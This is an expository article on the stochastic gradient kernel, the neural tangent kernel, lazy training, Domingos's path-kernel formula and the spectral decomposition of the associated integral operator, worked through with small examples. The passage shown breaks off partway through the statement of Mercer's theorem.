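# The stochastic gradient kernel and its integral operator: which target directions gradient training can learn

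## Networks as functions and errors as directions

The stochastic gradient kernel describes how training changes a neural network's outputs. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, and training changes them in small steps that reduce the error on example data. Since every output depends on the same parameters, a step that corrects the output at one input also shifts the output at others. The gradient kernel measures this effect for each pair of inputs. Averaging the kernel over the inputs gives an operator whose eigenfunctions separate the errors that training can correct from those it leaves unchanged. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, introduced the stochastic version, which covers training on random subsets of the data. Their paper extends Domingos's 2020 formula for plain gradient descent, which expresses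 the change in a model's output over training as a sum of contributions from the training examples, each weighted by the gradient kernel during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, had already worked out how the gradient kernel behaves when the network is very wide.

### Models, losses and gradient steps

A model with P parameters θ = (θ₁, …, θ_P) maps an input x to an output f(x,θ), which in this section is always a single number. For an image classifier, x is a list of pixel values and P may be many millions. For the straight line θ₁ + θ₂x, P is 2. Each choice of θ gives one function of x, so a model is a map from lists of numbers to functions. Most of the theory here comes from following how the function changes during training, rather than how the parameters change.

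Let f* be the target, the function that gives the right answer at every input. The residual Δ(x) = f*(x) − f(x,θ) is what the model still lacks at x. The squared loss is half the average of its square:

L(θ) = ½ E[Δ(x)²]

The average E runs over ρ, the probability distribution of inputs. The ½ cancels the 2 produced by differentiation. Guo and colleagues leave it out, which doubles the speeds in their formulas. In practice nobody knows ρ, so we minimise the average loss over N examples with known answers and hope the result carries over to new inputs. We start with the average over ρ because it is simpler.

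Gradient descent minimises the loss step by step. The gradient ∇L, the list of partial derivatives ∂L/∂θᵢ, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the opposite way:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Computing the gradient over all N examples at every step takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses the gradient of the loss on a random mini-batch of B examples. Every example is equally likely to be in the batch, so the mini-batch gradient equals the full gradient on average. The gradient from any single batch can point in a quite different direction, which makes the parameters jitter.

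If η shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows in proportion, the path of full-batch gradient descent becomes a smooth curve, the gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

A run of k steps corresponds to time t = kη. Differential equations are usually easier to solve than step-by-step recursions, so much of the theory starts with the flow. But η does not appear in the flow equation, so the flow misses every effect that depends on η, and these effects can be substantial. As Marion (2026) explains in *Edge Flow*, gradient descent at the large learning rates common in deep learning often runs at the "edge of stability", where the sharpest curvature of the loss stays near 2/η and the parameters oscillate as they gradually move downhill.

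### What a network can represent and what training finds

A model can represent a target if some setting of θ produces it, but gradient training from the usual random starting parameters may not reach such a setting. Universal approximation theorems show that a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. They don't show whether gradient training will find that approximation.

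Parity is the standard example. The task is to decide whether the number of 1s in a string of n bits is even or odd. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) cannot compute parity with a single layer. They counted how many single-bit flips change the answer, averaged over all strings. This average grows little faster than √n for a one-layer transformer, but it is n for parity. They also constructed weights with which a four-layer transformer computes parity, using ordinary softmax attention and no layer normalisation.

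Training nonetheless tends to miss them. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, trace the failure to the volume of parameter space that a function occupies. Parity has no string whose answer stays the same whichever single bit is flipped. In the transformers they analyse, the parameters that compute any function with this property on strings of every length form a set of zero volume, which a random starting point almost surely misses. The theorem is about volume and does not describe the optimiser's path, but they present it as a first step towards connecting the two.

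*Mind The Gap* (2025) attributes "expressivity-trainability gaps", where training fails to find solutions that a network can express, to two causes. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to converge to a good solution, and an architecture that can express everything still expresses some solutions far more easily than others. The evidence comes from neural compilation, which writes a known algorithm directly into a network's weights. This shows that a good solution exists, but ordinary training often fails to find it.

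Multiplication gives a cleaner comparison, because the same architecture succeeds under one training method and fails under another. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. When they trained it on questions and answers alone, it got fewer than 1% of the products right. When the training examples began with the intermediate working included and they gradually removed it, the model reached 100%. With questions and answers alone, the model learned the two lowest digits of the answer and the highest digit early, then the third-lowest. The loss on the other four digits never fell, and a 12-layer model with eight heads got stuck in the same way. Bai and colleagues attribute this to a local optimum. Whether a kernel would have predicted the failure is a separate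 question, but the pattern suggests that the error has parts, and that training removes some and leaves others.

### Functions as vectors

Splitting an error into parts takes some geometry. A vector in the plane is a list of two numbers. A function is a much longer list, with one entry for each input. The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and for functions an average over the input distribution takes the place of the sum:

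⟨g,h⟩ = E[g(x)h(x)]

The length of a function g is ‖g‖ = √⟨g,g⟩, and two functions are orthogonal when their inner product is zero. The space L²(ρ) consists of all functions with finite length. The squared loss is ½‖Δ‖², half the squared distance between the model and the target. The energy of a function is its squared length. When a function is a sum of orthogonal parts, its energy is the sum of their energies, by the Pythagorean theorem.

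If x is uniform on [−1,1], its probability density is ½. In *Orthogonal polynomials*, a chapter of their numerical computation textbook, Driscoll and Braun calculate the integrals of 1·1, 1·x and x·x over this interval as 2, 0 and 2/3. Multiplying these by the density shows that the constant function 1 has energy 1, the function x has energy 1/3, and the two are orthogonal. Orthogonality depends on the distribution as well as the functions. If x were uniform on [0,1] instead, the inner product of 1 and x would be ½.

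Now take a collection U of functions that is closed under adding and scaling, such as all straight lines. The projection of g onto U is the member p of U for which g − p is orthogonal to everything in U. It is also the member closest to g, and the short proof that Axler, in *Minimization Problems*, gives is Pythagoras' theorem. For any other u in U, the differences g − p and p − u are orthogonal, so

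‖g − u‖² = ‖g − p‖² + ‖p − u‖²

and the right-hand side is smallest when u = p.

The last tool is the eigenvector, a nonzero vector that a matrix only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. For example, the symmetric matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so these are eigenvectors with eigenvalues 3 and 1. Most vectors change direction when multiplied by A, as (1, 0) does when A sends it to (2, 1). The two eigenvectors are orthogonal, and every real symmetric n × n matrix has n mutually orthogonal eigenvectors.

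Eigenvectors make it easier to follow a vector v that changes according to dv/dt = −Av. Each coordinate of v affects how the other changes, but the components of v along the eigenvectors change independently, one shrinking as e^(−3t) and the other as e^(−t). If both 2s in the matrix are changed to 1s, the eigenvalues become 2 and 0. The new matrix sends (1, −1) to zero, so the component of v along it never shrinks, and a vector that starts at (1, 0) converges to (½, −½). The vectors that a matrix sends to zero make up its null space. Operators on functions have eigenfunctions and null spaces in the same sense.

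### A straight line trained on a parabola

Everything needed for a complete example is now in place. The model is θ₁ + θ₂x, the target is x², and x is uniform on [−1,1]. Differentiating the squared loss and applying gradient flow gives, for each parameter,

dθᵢ/dt = ⟨Δ, ∂f/∂θᵢ⟩

This holds for any differentiable model. Each parameter moves at a speed equal to the inner product of the residual with that parameter's derivative function ∂f/∂θᵢ, so any part of the residual that is orthogonal to all these derivatives has no effect on the parameters.

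For the straight line the derivatives are the functions 1 and x. Split the target as

x² = 1/3 + (x² − 1/3)

The average of x² is 1/3, so x² − 1/3 has inner product zero with 1. Its inner product with x is the average of x³ − x/3, which is also zero because the contributions from the positive and negative halves of the interval cancel. The constant 1/3 is therefore the projection of the parabola onto the straight lines. The target's energy, the average of x⁴, is 1/5. The constant accounts for 1/9 of that and x² − 1/3 for the remaining 4/45.

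Start from θ₁ = θ₂ = 0. The two equations become dθ₁/dt = 1/3 − θ₁ and dθ₂/dt = −θ₂/3. The slope stays at zero, the intercept climbs towards 1/3 as (1 − e^(−t))/3, and the energy of the residual is

‖Δ‖² = 4/45 + e^(−2t)/9

It starts at 0.2, falls to about 0.104 by t = 1, and is within half a percent of its limit, 4/45 (roughly 0.089), by t = 3. Training longer can't reduce it below this limit because four ninths of the original energy is in a direction that neither parameter can affect.

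Finite steps do not help the line fit the parabola either. Gradient descent multiplies the intercept's error by 1 − η at each step, so it converges for η below 2 and diverges for η above 2. This is the 2/η threshold again, because the largest curvature of this loss is 1. With mini-batches, a batch containing only x = 1 pushes the intercept up from 1/3 and one containing only x = 0 pushes it down, so the line fluctuates around the straight line closest to the parabola. These fluctuations can only add error.

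A different input distribution does change the result. With x uniform on [0,1], the closest line to x² is x − 1/6, and the energy left over is 1/180, a sixteenth of what it was. The target and the model are unchanged, but the parabola is much closer to a straight line over half the range.

In this example, the model can neither learn the target nor represent it, because no straight line is a parabola. The derivatives 1 and x do not depend on the parameters, so the errors that training can correct stay the same throughout. A network's derivatives, however, depend on θ, a complication that Jacot and colleagues point out when they move from models like the straight line to networks.

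Adding one term to the line gives the model θ₁ + θ₂x + θ₃²x², which can represent the target exactly, with θ₃ = 1 and the other two parameters at zero. The model's derivative with respect to θ₃ is 2θ₃x², which vanishes when θ₃ = 0. If all three parameters start at zero, θ₃ never moves, and gradient flow ends at the constant 1/3 with the same remaining error of 4/45. If θ₃ starts at 0.01 instead, the derivative is 0.02x², which is not orthogonal to the residual x² − 1/3. So θ₃ grows, the derivative grows with it, and the flow reaches the parabola.

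A network with millions of parameters has millions of such derivative functions, all changing as it trains, so nobody can find the split by inspection. We need a way to determine which parts of the network's target are like 1/3, which are like x² − 1/3, and whether the answer stays fixed during training.

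## The kernel made from parameter gradients

One way to find the split is to leave out the parameters and calculate how a correction at one input changes the outputs at other inputs.

Take one training input x' and one gradient step on its loss, ½Δ(x')². The gradient of this loss is −Δ(x')∇f(x',θ), where ∇f(x',θ) lists the P derivatives ∂f/∂θᵢ at x'. The step therefore adds ηΔ(x')∇f(x',θ) to the parameters. By the chain rule, a small change in the parameters changes the output at another input x by roughly its inner product with ∇f(x,θ), so

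change in f(x) ≈ ηΔ(x')⟨∇f(x,θ), ∇f(x',θ)⟩

with an error of order η². The inner product is the gradient kernel:

K(x,x') = ⟨∇f(x,θ), ∇f(x',θ)⟩

The kernel is the factor that converts an error Δ(x') at x' into a change in the model's output at x. For losses other than the squared loss, Δ(x') is replaced by minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at x'.

The straight line θ₁ + θ₂x has gradient (1, x) with respect to its parameters, so its kernel is 1 + xx'. Suppose both parameters start at zero, the target is x², and we take one step with η = 0.1 on the example at x' = 1. The residual there is 1, so both parameters rise to 0.1. The output rises by 0.2 at x = 1, by 0.1 at x = 0 and not at all at x = −1, in proportion to the kernel values 2, 1 and 0. The step improves the fit at x = 1 but worsens it at x = 0, where the output was already correct.

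Two inputs can have a large kernel value, which people often describe as high similarity, without being close together. For the line, K(1,10) is 11 while K(1,1) is 2. Guo and colleagues point out that two inputs can be far apart in ordinary distance and close in gradient space, or the reverse.

The kernel is symmetric, because the order of the two vectors in an inner product doesn't matter. It is also positive semidefinite: for any inputs x₁, …, x_N and any numbers c₁, …, c_N,

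Σₙ Σₘ cₙcₘK(xₙ,xₘ) = ‖Σₙ cₙ∇f(xₙ,θ)‖² ≥ 0

Under gradient flow on N examples, the training loss falls at a rate of 1/N² times this sum, with the residuals as the cₙ. So the loss never rises, but it can stop falling while the residuals are still nonzero. If a straight line is trained on the inputs −1, 0 and 1 and its residuals are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3, the three weighted gradients cancel and training stops. These are the residuals of the line that best fits the parabola at these three points.

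For a network with several outputs, K(x,x') is a matrix whose (i,j) entry is the inner product of output i's gradient at x with output j's gradient at x'.

### The neural tangent kernel

A finite network's gradient kernel depends on its random starting parameters and changes as the parameters change during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that in a suitable limit the kernel does neither. They call the gradient kernel of any network its neural tangent kernel (NTK), but *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) calls the finite version the "empirical" tangent kernel. From here on, "NTK" refers only to the limiting kernel.

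The widths of the hidden layers go to infinity, while the number of layers, the training set and the training time stay fixed. The scaling matters as much as the width. In a network with one hidden layer of n units, it looks like this:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x)

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the weights aⱼ and the entries of wⱼ start as independent standard Gaussian numbers. A sum of n independent terms of ordinary size and average zero is typically of size √n, so the factor 1/√n keeps the output at a moderate size. Differentiating with respect to all the weights gives the kernel

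K(x,x') = (1/n) Σⱼ [σ(wⱼ·x)σ(wⱼ·x') + aⱼ²σ'(wⱼ·x)σ'(wⱼ·x')(x·x')]

This kernel is an average of n independent random terms. By the law of large numbers, it approaches a fixed value as n grows, so two very wide networks with different random weights start with almost the same kernel. Jacot and colleagues extended the argument to deeper networks one layer at a time. Their limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights.

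When n is large, the kernel stays nearly constant during training because each weight barely moves. The derivative of the output with respect to any one weight is of order 1/√n, so in a fixed training time each weight moves by order 1/√n. The product of the two is the weight's effect on the output, which is of order 1/n. About n of these effects add up, so the output changes by order 1. But the kernel is an average of terms that each change only by order 1/√n, so it also changes only by order 1/√n.

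Experiments support this. Jacot and colleagues trained networks of width 500 and 10,000 for 200 steps. The narrower network's kernel grew noticeably, while the wider one's stayed almost fixed. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 2¹⁷ steps (about 131,000). As the width n increased, the relative change in the kernel shrank even faster than 1/√n, at closer to 1/n.

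Once the gradients stop changing, the network behaves like its linearisation,

f(x,θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x,θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩

which is linear in θ, as the straight line was. It can still be a very complicated function of x. Lee and colleagues proved that, below a threshold learning rate, a wide network's outputs stay within order 1/√n of this linear model's throughout training. The factor 1/√n need not be written into the network either. Under the usual convention, the starting weights themselves are smaller, and the same behaviour follows if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to the width.

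### Lazy training without width

Infinite width is not essential, as Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed. They call training lazy when the model stays close to its linearisation until training stops. For the squared loss this happens when

‖Δ‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² is much less than 1,

where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the model with respect to its parameters, taken at the start. Multiplying the model by a large number α divides this ratio by α, provided the initial output stays near zero. The parameters then need to move only a little to produce a large change in the output, and over such a short distance the gradients hardly change.

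A model with one parameter illustrates this. The model f = α(θ² − 1)x² starts at θ = 1, where its output is zero, and is trained towards x². The ratio above is then 1/(2α). Training ends when θ² = 1 + 1/α. The kernel is 4α²θ²x²x'², so it grows by a factor of 1 + 1/α during training. It doubles when α = 1 but grows by only 1% when α = 100.

Infinite width does not guarantee lazy training. If the sum over hidden units is multiplied by 1/n instead of 1/√n, and the learning rate grows with n to compensate, the amount each weight moves does not shrink as the network widens. Chizat and colleagues describe this as the boundary case, where the limit is a different set of equations, known as the mean-field limit, and the kernel keeps changing during training.

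It is less certain that lazy training accurately describes practical networks. Lee and colleagues found that linearised models predicted the training of real architectures well, including a wide residual network for images. But when Chizat and colleagues pushed standard convolutional networks into the lazy regime, the networks performed worse than they normally do, and no better than some classical linear methods. Lazy training therefore seems unlikely to be why deep learning works so well on images.

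### Domingos's formula

The gradient kernel can also describe a whole training run when it does move. Write K_t for the kernel at time t. Adding it up over the run gives the path kernel:

K_path(x,x') = ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x,x') dt

Let ℓ'ₙ(t) be the derivative of the loss on example n with respect to the output at xₙ, which for the squared loss is −Δ(xₙ) at time t. Domingos's formula is then

f(x,θ_T) = f(x,θ₀) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x,xₙ)ℓ'ₙ(t) dt

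The proof repeats the one-step calculation in continuous time. By the chain rule, the output at x changes at the speed

df(x,θ_t)/dt = ⟨∇f(x,θ_t), dθ/dt⟩

Gradient flow on the average training loss moves the parameters at the speed

dθ/dt = −(1/N) Σₙ ℓ'ₙ(t)∇f(xₙ,θ_t)

Substituting the second equation into the first turns each inner product of gradients into a kernel value:

df(x,θ_t)/dt = −(1/N) Σₙ K_t(x,xₙ)ℓ'ₙ(t)

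Integrating from 0 to T gives the formula. It holds for any differentiable model f trained by gradient flow on an average of differentiable losses, so it can't explain by itself why neural networks do better than other models.

We can check this on the line and the parabola, averaging over ρ instead of over examples. The kernel is 1 + xx', and the residual has average e^(−t)/3 and zero inner product with x. The speed at every x is therefore e^(−t)/3. Integrating it from 0 to T gives (1 − e^(−T))/3, the intercept found earlier.

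### Whether a trained network is a kernel machine

A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs:

g(x) = b + Σₙ aₙK(x,xₙ)

The weights aₙ and the offset b are fixed numbers. Usually someone chooses the kernel before training, and training only sets the numbers. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), Domingos argued that deep networks amount to the same thing, a method that memorises its data and predicts from similarity to it. To get there he multiplied and divided each term in the sum by the path kernel, which gives the weights

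aₙ(x) = −(1/N) ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x,xₙ)ℓ'ₙ(t) dt / ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x,xₙ) dt

The trained output is then f(x,θ₀) + Σₙ aₙ(x)K_path(x,xₙ). It looks like a kernel machine, except that the weights aₙ(x) depend on the query x and the initial output f(x,θ₀) replaces the constant b.

The weights' dependence on x is a serious problem because it lets practically any function be written as a kernel machine. Wherever the path kernel is nonzero, we can divide the desired output by it and use the result as the weight, which recovers the output exactly. The integral formula is a real constraint, but writing it as a kernel machine adds nothing to it.

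In his lecture slides *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, Domingos replies that the coefficients "depend on x, but only through kernels". This is true, but they depend on the kernel's value at every moment of training, and the path kernel is only the total of those values. Suppose the only training example has residual 1 in the first half of training and 0.1 in the second. One query's kernel value with that example is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, and another query's is 0 and then 1. Their path kernel values are equal, so a kernel machine with fixed weights must give them equal outputs. Under the integral formula, the first query's output changes ten times as much as the second's.

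Domingos's slides also give a version that moves the loss derivative inside the kernel, leaving every weight equal to −1. The resulting function, ∫ℓ'ₙ(t)K_t(x,xₙ)dt, includes the loss derivative for the training input but not for the query. It is therefore not symmetric in its two inputs, so it is no longer a kernel. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* to a related construction that uses the absolute value of the loss derivative.

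The kernel's dependence on the path is less of a problem for Domingos's definition, which allows a kernel to be "predefined or learned", than for his conclusion. He uses the formula to dispute the claim that deep networks discover new representations, arguing that they are only kernel machines with a particular kernel. But nobody can write that kernel down before training, since it depends on the data, the labels and every parameter value along the way. The kernel may contain whatever the network learned about representing its inputs.

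His description is right when K_t stays constant. K_t then cancels from the numerator and denominator of aₙ(x), leaving the average loss derivative, which doesn't depend on x. Lazy training therefore produces a kernel machine, apart from the initial output. When K_t changes, *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) gives the most accurate reading. It observes that the time derivative of the network is exactly a kernel machine. At each moment, its kernel is K_t and its weights are −ℓ'ₙ(t)/N, which don't depend on x. The trained network is its initial output plus the integral of these kernel machines' outputs over training time.

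### Finite steps and the exact path kernel

Real training takes finite steps, for which Domingos's formula is only approximate. Courtois and colleagues proved a version with a sum over steps in place of the integral, whose error is of the order of the sum of the squared learning rates. With T/η equal steps this comes to order η. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, worked out what the integral formula misses at that order under full-batch gradient descent:

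−(η/2N) Σₙ ∫₀ᵀ ∇f(x,θ_t)ᵀ∇²L(θ_t)∇f(xₙ,θ_t) ℓ'ₙ(t) dt

The matrix ∇²L of second derivatives of the loss gives extra weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply. The corrected flow still differs from gradient descent by an error of order η². In the parabola example, the curvature along the intercept is 1, so the correction raises the decay rate of the intercept's error from 1 to 1 + η/2. At η = 0.1, one gradient descent step multiplies the intercept's error by 0.9. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies it by 0.9048 and the corrected flow by 0.9003. Mini-batches also make the path random, which adds further terms.

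Bell and colleagues removed the approximation altogether. During one step the parameters jump from θₛ to θₛ₊₁. They join the two points with a straight line and follow the output at x along it. The direction of travel is fixed by the training gradients at the start of the step, while the gradient at x changes on the way. The fundamental theorem of calculus then gives the exact change in output:

−(η/N) Σₙ ℓ'ₙ ⟨∫₀¹ ∇f(x,θₛ + u(θₛ₊₁ − θₛ)) du, ∇f(xₙ,θₛ)⟩

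This pairing isn't symmetric either, because the query's gradient is averaged over the step while each training gradient is taken at the start of the step. Bell and colleagues restore symmetry by labeling every input as a training point or a query. Their exact path kernel uses the gradient at the start of the step for training points and the gradient as it changes over the step for queries. With the labels included, the kernel is symmetric and positive semidefinite.

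The kernel reproduced the outputs of a small network that sorted points in 100 dimensions into three classes, matching them to machine precision. This test approximated the integral with 100 evaluations along each training step. A second test, on a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, used 200 evaluations per step. A single evaluation per step, which corresponds to the earlier discrete path kernel, did not match the network closely.

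This is a real improvement, but it comes with several concessions:

- In general the result is an ensemble, with a separate kernel machine for each training step. It reduces to a single machine if the loss derivatives stay constant during training.
- Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, meets that condition only if the network includes the final log-softmax, the operation that turns raw scores into log-probabilities. The derivative is then −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the log-softmax belongs to the loss, the argument fails.
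- Squared error does not meet the condition, because its derivative changes whenever the output does. Bell and colleagues leave open what else might make a single kernel possible.
- The initial output must be the same for every input. They arrange this by setting the last layer's weights to zero.
- The same input can have different kernel values as a training point and as a query, so the representation may be discontinuous.

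The second concession matters most because the training error is still in the formula. The gradient of a log-probability contains the difference between the correct answer and the predicted probabilities, so including the log-softmax in the network moves the error from the weights into the kernel. As the network fits an example better, that example's gradient shrinks and it contributes less. The equivalence is exact, but its kernel already contains most of what we would want a theory of training to explain. A later generalisation, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), gives up the single kernel to cover more cases and describes the result as "no longer strictly a kernel".

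Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *Analyzing Generalization of Neural Networks through Loss Path Kernels*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference in 2023, kept symmetry and constant weights by changing what the formula predicts. Their loss path kernel compares gradients of the loss instead of gradients of the output. For examples z = (x,y) and z' = (x',y'), it is

K_loss(z,z') = ∫₀ᵀ ⟨∇ℓ(θ_t,z), ∇ℓ(θ_t,z')⟩ dt

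The same proof as before, applied to the loss, gives

ℓ(θ_T,z) = ℓ(θ₀,z) − (1/N) Σₙ K_loss(z,zₙ)

Every weight is −1/N, and both examples enter in the same way. However, z includes the correct answer y, so the formula gives the loss on an example whose answer we already know and can't predict an unknown answer. The initial loss also varies with z, which is why Chen and colleagues call the result a "general" kernel machine. Neither limitation matters much for bounding the gap between training loss and loss on new data, which was their purpose. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) builds on the same kernel.

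### Corrections centred on training inputs

The dispute is about whether one kernel and one set of weights can describe a whole training run. The equation before integration is not in doubt. For the squared loss it is

df(x,θ_t)/dt = (1/N) Σₙ Δ(xₙ)K_t(x,xₙ)

For a fixed training input xₙ, K_t(x,xₙ) is a function of x, called the kernel function centred on xₙ. Every first-order correction is a linear combination of these N functions, with the residuals at the training inputs as coefficients. At a given moment, different training labels would change the coefficients but not the functions. The correction at that moment does not change any part of the error that is orthogonal to all N functions.

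Each kernel function is a combination of the parameter derivatives ∂f/∂θᵢ. For the straight-line model it is 1 + xₙx, which is also a straight line, so more training inputs can never add a parabola. Adding the term θ₃²x² to the model adds 4θ₃²xₙ²x² to each kernel function, so the parabola's share of every correction depends on the current size of θ₃.

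## From kernel to integral operator: the spectral theorem and Mercer's decomposition

With N training inputs, every correction combines N kernel functions. If gradient flow minimises the population loss ½‖Δ‖² instead, an average over ρ replaces the sum over training inputs, and the output at x changes at the speed

df(x,θ)/dt = ∫ K(x,x')Δ(x') dρ(x')

The integral turns the residual into another function, the current rate of correction. Doing the same to any function g in L²(ρ) defines the integral operator T:

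(Tg)(x) = ∫ K(x,x')g(x') dρ(x')

The target stays fixed while the network changes, so the residual obeys

dΔ/dt = −TΔ

This residual equation holds throughout gradient flow for any differentiable model, if T uses the kernel at the current parameters. T is linear however complicated the network is, so we can treat the residual like the vector v in dv/dt = −Av and look for the eigenfunctions of T.

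### From residual to parameters and back

T is a combination of two simpler maps. The map J turns a parameter change v, a list of P numbers, into the first-order change it makes in the function:

(Jv)(x) = ⟨∇f(x,θ), v⟩ = Σᵢ vᵢ ∂f(x,θ)/∂θᵢ

The map J* goes the other way, from a function to a list of P numbers:

J*g = E[g(x)∇f(x,θ)]

J* is the adjoint of J, meaning that ⟨Jv, g⟩ = ⟨v, J*g⟩ for every v and g. For a matrix, the adjoint is the transpose. Applying J* to the residual gives −∇L, the direction in which gradient flow moves the parameters. Applying J to that direction gives the change in the function, so T = JJ*.

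The factorisation makes two properties of T easy to see. T is self-adjoint, the counterpart of a symmetric matrix, because ⟨Tg, h⟩ and ⟨g, Th⟩ both equal ⟨J*g, J*h⟩. And for every g,

⟨g, Tg⟩ = ‖J*g‖² ≥ 0

so no eigenvalue of T is negative. The quantity ‖J*g‖² is the squared length of the loss gradient when the residual is g. If Tg = 0, this gradient is zero, which means that g is orthogonal to every ∂f/∂θᵢ. The null space of T therefore consists of exactly those residuals that leave all the parameters where they are.

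Reversing the order of the two maps gives J*J, the P × P second-moment matrix of the gradients, with entries E[∂f/∂θᵢ · ∂f/∂θⱼ]. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as T. Suppose J*Jv = λv, where v has length 1 and λ > 0. Applying J to both sides gives T(Jv) = λ(Jv). The function Jv is not zero, because its squared length is ⟨v, J*Jv⟩ = λ. So φ = Jv/√λ is a mode of T with unit length, and J*φ/√λ = v.

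*On Learning with Integral Operators* (Rosasco, Belkin and De Vito, 2010) uses this argument with a possibly infinite-dimensional space in place of the P parameters, so the correspondence still holds at infinite width. It also gives the sum of the eigenvalues as the average of K(x,x) over ρ. For a finite network, we can check this by summing the diagonal of J*J, which gives E‖∇f‖².

### At most P modes

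Every function in the range of J is a linear combination of the P functions ∂f/∂θᵢ, so T has rank at most P. It therefore has at most P positive eigenvalues, counted with multiplicity, and fewer if some of the derivatives are linear combinations of others. If L²(ρ) is infinite-dimensional, as it is whenever ρ has a density, then so is the null space of T. Adding finitely many parameters can shrink the null space, but it remains infinite-dimensional.

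When there are M possible inputs, L²(ρ) has at most M dimensions, and a network with at least M parameters could have no null space. But M is usually far larger than the number of parameters. There are about 1.07 billion strings of 30 bits, so if all of them can occur, a network with a million parameters has a null space of more than a billion dimensions. For greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, M is about 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

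We can't tell much from these counts about how well the network will do on a particular target, because the target could lie entirely in the few directions that T does not send to zero.

### The two modes of a straight line

For the straight line θ₁ + θ₂x with x uniform on [−1,1], we can find the modes by hand. The kernel is 1 + xx', so

(Tg)(x) = ⟨1, g⟩ + ⟨x, g⟩x

The functions 1 and x are orthogonal, with energies 1 and 1/3, so T sends 1 to itself and x to x/3. Scaling both functions to unit length gives the modes φ₁ = 1, with eigenvalue 1, and φ₂ = √3 x, with eigenvalue 1/3. T sends any function orthogonal to both, such as x² − 1/3, to zero, so all its other eigenvalues are zero.

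The matrix J*J has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1/3), which gives the same two eigenvalues. They add up to 4/3, the average of K(x,x) = 1 + x². The modes also rebuild the kernel:

1 · φ₁(x)φ₁(x') + (1/3) · φ₂(x)φ₂(x') = 1 + xx'

If x is uniform on [0,1] instead, the rows of J*J are (1, ½) and (½, 1/3). The eigenvalues of this matrix are (4 ± √13)/6, or about 1.27 and 0.066. Each mode mixes the constant with x. The two modes still span the straight lines, but their eigenvalues differ by a factor of about 19 rather than 3.

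### The spectral theorem

Unlike a symmetric matrix, a self-adjoint operator on functions may have no eigenfunctions. For example, the operator that multiplies each function g(x) on [0,1] by x is self-adjoint, but xg(x) = λg(x) forces g to be zero everywhere except at x = λ.

The missing condition is compactness. An operator is compact if it maps any sequence of functions of bounded length to a sequence with a convergent subsequence. Roughly, this means a finite matrix can approximate the operator as closely as we like.

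The spectral theorem says that for a compact self-adjoint operator T, L²(ρ) has an orthonormal basis of eigenfunctions φᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ, and

Tg = Σᵢ λᵢ⟨g, φᵢ⟩φᵢ

Each nonzero eigenvalue has only finitely many independent eigenfunctions. If there are infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues, they tend to zero.

The integral operator of a kernel K is compact whenever the average of K(x,x')² over independent pairs of inputs is finite. Gheondea's (2025) survey, *An Operator Theoretical Approach to Mercer's Theorem*, traces this result to David Hilbert and Erhard Schmidt. The condition is easy to meet for a gradient kernel. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives K(x,x')² ≤ K(x,x)K(x',x'), so it is enough for the average of K(x,x), the squared length of the gradient at x, to be finite. The kernel need not be continuous, and the inputs can be unbounded, as Gaussian inputs are.

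Eigenvalues that tend to zero make infinitely wide networks harder to analyse. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2024) contrasts this with training on a finite sample, where the matrix of kernel values has finitely many eigenvalues and a single positive lower bound can cover all of them throughout training. The operator's eigenvalues have no such bound, so no single exponential rate applies to every error.

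Outside simple examples, the eigenfunctions have to be computed numerically. The first is the unit-length function g that maximizes ⟨g, Tg⟩, or equivalently the unit-length residual that produces the longest gradient. Kamkari, Nabizadeh and Solomon (2026), in *Learning Orthonormal Bases for Function Spaces*, extend this to find all the eigenfunctions together. For each orthonormal basis, they sum the values ⟨gᵢ, Tgᵢ⟩ with strictly decreasing weights, and they prove that the basis with the largest sum consists of the eigenfunctions in decreasing order of eigenvalue. They represent the change of basis with a neural network, and they apply the method to a neural tangent kernel, among other examples.

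### What Mercer's theorem adds

The spectral theorem already gives an expansion of the kernel,

K(x,x') = Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x')

but it holds only in the mean-square sense over random pairs of inputs. This can leave individual values wrong. Consider a kernel that equals 1 when x = x' and 0 otherwise, with x uniform on [0,1]. It is symmetric and positive semidefinite. Two random inputs almost surely differ, so T sends every function to zero and every term of the expansion is zero. Yet K(x,x) is 1 at every x.

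Mercer's theorem rules this out under three conditions:

- The inputs lie in a compact metric space X, such as a closed and bounded region.
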